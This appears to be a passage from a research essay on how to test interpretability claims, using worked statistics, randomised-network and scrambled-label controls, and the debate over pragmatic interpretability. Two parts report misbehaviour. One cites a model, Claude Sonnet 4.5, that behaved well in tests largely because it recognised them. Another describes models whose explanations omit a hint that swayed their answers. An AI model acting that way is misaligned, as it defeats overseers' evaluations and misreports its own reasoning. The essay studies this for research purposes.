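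The intervention should also leave unrelated tasks unchanged. Better formatting, better confidence or extra computation would often improve performance on those tasks too, while a trade-off such as LASER's would reduce it. The explanation has to determine which tasks count as unrelated. Copy suppression, for example, predicts an effect on almost any text with repeated words, so a change on such text would support it. Even a perfectly specific effect can come from a trained edit that adds something new to the model.

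### The tests applied to an invented claim

Suppose a language model gets 60% of questions like this one right: "A rope is 3 metres long. Ana cuts off 40 centimetres. How many centimetres are left?" Researchers notice that attention head H attends to the unit in the last sentence. They propose that H carries the requested unit to the end of the prompt, but too weakly. They try ten strengths for H's output on 500 questions and find that tripling it raises accuracy to 72%. They then run the eight tests on 500 new questions. Without the change to H, the model again gets 300 right.

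| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate data | 68% correct, with 60 answers corrected and 20 spoiled |
| Matched random components | Of 99 similar heads tuned in the same way, 3 gain at least 8 points |
| Disruption without content | Noise as large as the added output gives 61% |
| Best edit elsewhere | A trained edit gives 75% at H and at 6 of 20 random heads |
| Opposite intervention | Removing H gives 45%, while removing similar heads gives 58% on average |
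| Content swap | With "metres" in place of "centimetres" in what H reads, 140 of 200 answers switch to metres |
| Individual items | 50 of 90 answers in the wrong unit become right, and 10 of 110 other wrong answers do |
| Unrelated tasks | Accuracy on questions without units goes from 80% to 79% |

Of the 12-point gain, 4 points came from choosing the intervention strength on the same questions used to measure the gain, which leaves 8. The remaining gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 80 changed answers had been equally likely to become right or wrong, the net change would typically have been about √80, or 9 answers, but it was 40. The comparison with 99 heads gives p = 0.04, and noise accounts for at most about one point of the gain.

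The trained edits suggest that these errors can be corrected from places other than H, but they don't weaken the claim that H carries the unit, which the content swap supports directly. As a further control, the researchers swap in what H reads from a question with different numbers but the same unit, and only 4 of 200 answers change unit. If the swap to "metres" had also changed only 4 answers, the gain and the harm from removing H would stand, but the researchers would have to conclude that H contributes something other than the unit.

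The second half of the explanation, that H is too weak, has less support. Tripling H's output corrected 50 of the 90 unit errors, so something else probably causes many of the rest. The explanation also doesn't account for the 20 answers that became wrong.

### Comparison with randomised networks

Several recent proposals would turn some of these checks into standards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends repeating the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights and calculating p with the formula above. A finding counts only if the trained network does better than nearly all the random ones.

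The paper applied this to probes. On BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers. In a third experiment, on Pythia-160M, the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the last layer still explained about 38% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. Only the amount by which the trained model exceeds that figure is evidence of what its layers had learned.

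Using a network with random weights as a control for performance gains requires care, because such a network usually has no performance to improve. The control suits pruning well, because if the search for a mask finds an equally small and accurate circuit in a random network, the search is creating the performance. It suits claims about interference less well, since a random network has neither the ability nor the interference. Some of the paper's other suggestions, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy, suit these claims better.

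The paper separates estimation error, which comes from limited samples and lucky choices, from a mismatch between the measure and the claim. A mismatch occurs, for example, when researchers measure whether a concept can be read from activations and conclude that the network computes it. Randomised networks help with both problems, but not when incompatible explanations fit the same results equally well, as a small example from the paper shows. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting only one of the nodes to zero leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B that no amount of extra data can break. A new intervention, setting A to 1 when X is 0, breaks the tie because the network then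 outputs 1, which a circuit containing only B would not predict.

### Confidence sequences for intervention scores

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) addresses a narrower problem. A standard 95% confidence interval is valid only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. In practice they watch the score as it comes in and may stop when it looks good, which makes errors more likely. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so researchers can stop at any point and still have a valid interval.

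For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends on each side of the average after n tests by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

The values of δₙ for all n add up to 0.05, which keeps the total risk of error at 5%. After 2,000 tests the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval planned for exactly 2,000 tests. Researchers who report the best of 144 attention heads can divide the 5% by 144, which widens the margin only to 0.078.

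A second version gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below m. The odds are fair if m is right, and in that case the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. Researchers can therefore discard every m for which the gambler reaches 20 coins, and the remaining values form the interval.

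On the naming task in GPT-2 small, patching circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 95.9–97.2% of the clean score. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. Establishing the same for the three-head circuit took 110 prompts. These circuits are very different explanations with similar scores, so measuring the score precisely doesn't show which explanation is right. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so a circuit that outperforms the clean run looks perfectly faithful.

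A result with a narrow interval can also depend heavily on the choice of intervention. In an experiment on a handwritten-digit classifier, a simplified network kept half the units in one layer. The test swapped some of those units' values between two images and checked whether the simplified and original networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* states that its method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not guarantee that the quantity captures the mechanism.

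### A control for each kind of evidence

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for testing the meaning of the claim, under which each kind of evidence has to beat a control that keeps the procedure but removes the identity of the thing under test.

The experiments concern how language models explain their own answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a hint, a sentence in which a "domain expert" favoured a wrong option. In the three main models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64–68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the hint.

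| Evidence | Rival cause | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for producing any text | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The chosen components recovered 1.85 times as much as random ones, short of the required 2 |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explaining run | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different hint | Nearly equal changes, 0.194 with the original hint and 0.189 with the other |
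| A direction in the activations predicts which option the hint named | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | The scrambled direction reproduced 61–76% of the largest effect |

An ordinary random control would not have revealed the problem in the last row. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the real direction had a clearly larger effect than removing a random direction drawn to match the spread of the model's activations. But removing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect. Eftekharizadeh required this control to reproduce less than half of it, so the claim failed. The comparison isn't perfect, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

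Results from another model, Llama 3.2 1B, show the value of testing on data not used for design choices. On the data used for those choices, removing the direction had a positive effect, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the estimate was slightly negative and the interval included zero. A second intervention on the same model, which replaced the activation's value along the direction with its value under a different hint, met the standard. But the edits along the real direction were roughly 3 and 12 times as large as those along the two control directions, even though all the direction vectors had the same length. The size of such an edit depends on how much the activation varies along the vector, so researchers who use matched controls should measure the size of their edits.

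Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed control only that the claim is not established, since a model could use the hint by a route that nobody tested. The effects were also tiny, at most 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the hint. The study shows that a scrambled control can catch what a random one misses, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen with the much larger gains in the seven cases.

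The scrambled control would probably not have exposed the weakness in the truthfulness case. A direction fitted to shuffled labels would be mostly noise, and LLaMA-7B's score hardly rose when Li and colleagues shifted the chosen heads' activations in random directions, so the real directions would have passed the test. The weakness was in the claim about location, and it took trained edits at other heads to reveal it.

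Confidence sequences address only statistical error. Comparison with randomised networks addresses statistical error and some mismatches between the measure and the claim. Eftekharizadeh's controls mainly address the meaning of the claim, although the rule of analysing the test data only once also guards against lucky selection.

### Whether a useful gain needs a faithful explanation

Many researchers care more about whether a method works than whether the explanation behind it is faithful. Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) how his team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now prefers measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal and that it can test on current models. Orgad and colleagues likewise want to judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions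 it makes possible outside the field.

Nanda's talk gives an example from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. This made the test more informative, even though the researchers did not have a full account of how the model recognises tests.

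This position has a lot in its favour, because someone who needs a fairer classifier for biographies like those in the SHIFT experiment can use the improved classifier whatever its features mean. A pragmatic researcher would also accept deleting the gendered words instead, if that worked as well and took less effort. For such uses, the important checks are tests on fresh data and unrelated tasks, and a comparison with the best simple method. Content swaps matter much less. The gain still has to be real, however, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which takes a similarly pragmatic view, argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it lacks a null comparison or an error range.

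The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when a field judges work by both understanding and improvement on a metric, the metric comes to matter more. Research on a network's internals takes extra resources but has to compete with methods that ignore the internals, so only the work that wins that comparison survives. This is a prediction about researchers' incentives. The LASER results show how it could come true, since a search not guided by any mechanistic explanation produced some of the largest gains in accuracy.

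*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives a more basic reason to want understanding. Engineers who fix a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares this to changing settings in broken software until it runs again. A commenter on the essay replies that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair and negative heads make even a reasonably robust partial account hard to reach. The naming task supports that reply, because even in GPT-2 small the effect of removing one group of heads depended heavily on which others were present. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that every current technique scores zero on the strictest existing measures. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) holds that both camps are right about something important but also miss something.

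How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what people want to use it for. If a modified model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, but only in situations drawn from the same source as the tests. To predict failures in kinds of situations the tests didn't include, they have to reason from how the model works, and a false explanation can lead them to the wrong answer.

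*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that translates into Spanish and so has to give "the doctor" a gender. Suppose that in the data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines whether the model uses the masculine form. The neuron could respond to doctors or to men. Both explanations fit all the data, and an intervention on the neuron would have the same effect under either. But they predict different translations for a female doctor, and the model is biased only if the neuron responds to doctors. Choosing between the explanations is therefore necessary for predicting how the model will treat women, though not for translating the existing data correctly.

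The Sonnet 4.5 example also depends on a faithful explanation of what the vector did. The 8% figure is a good estimate of hidden misbehaviour if the vector removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. If the vector instead weakened the model's restraint in general, the intervention caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Testing an unrelated vector of the same size would help distinguish these possibilities, as it would for a performance gain.

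Correct predictions about new situations can be both useful in practice and evidence that an explanation is faithful. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the full model's bracket errors on very long lists. This helps anyone who wants to find failures before users do, and it is better evidence of faithfulness than a higher score from the pruned network.
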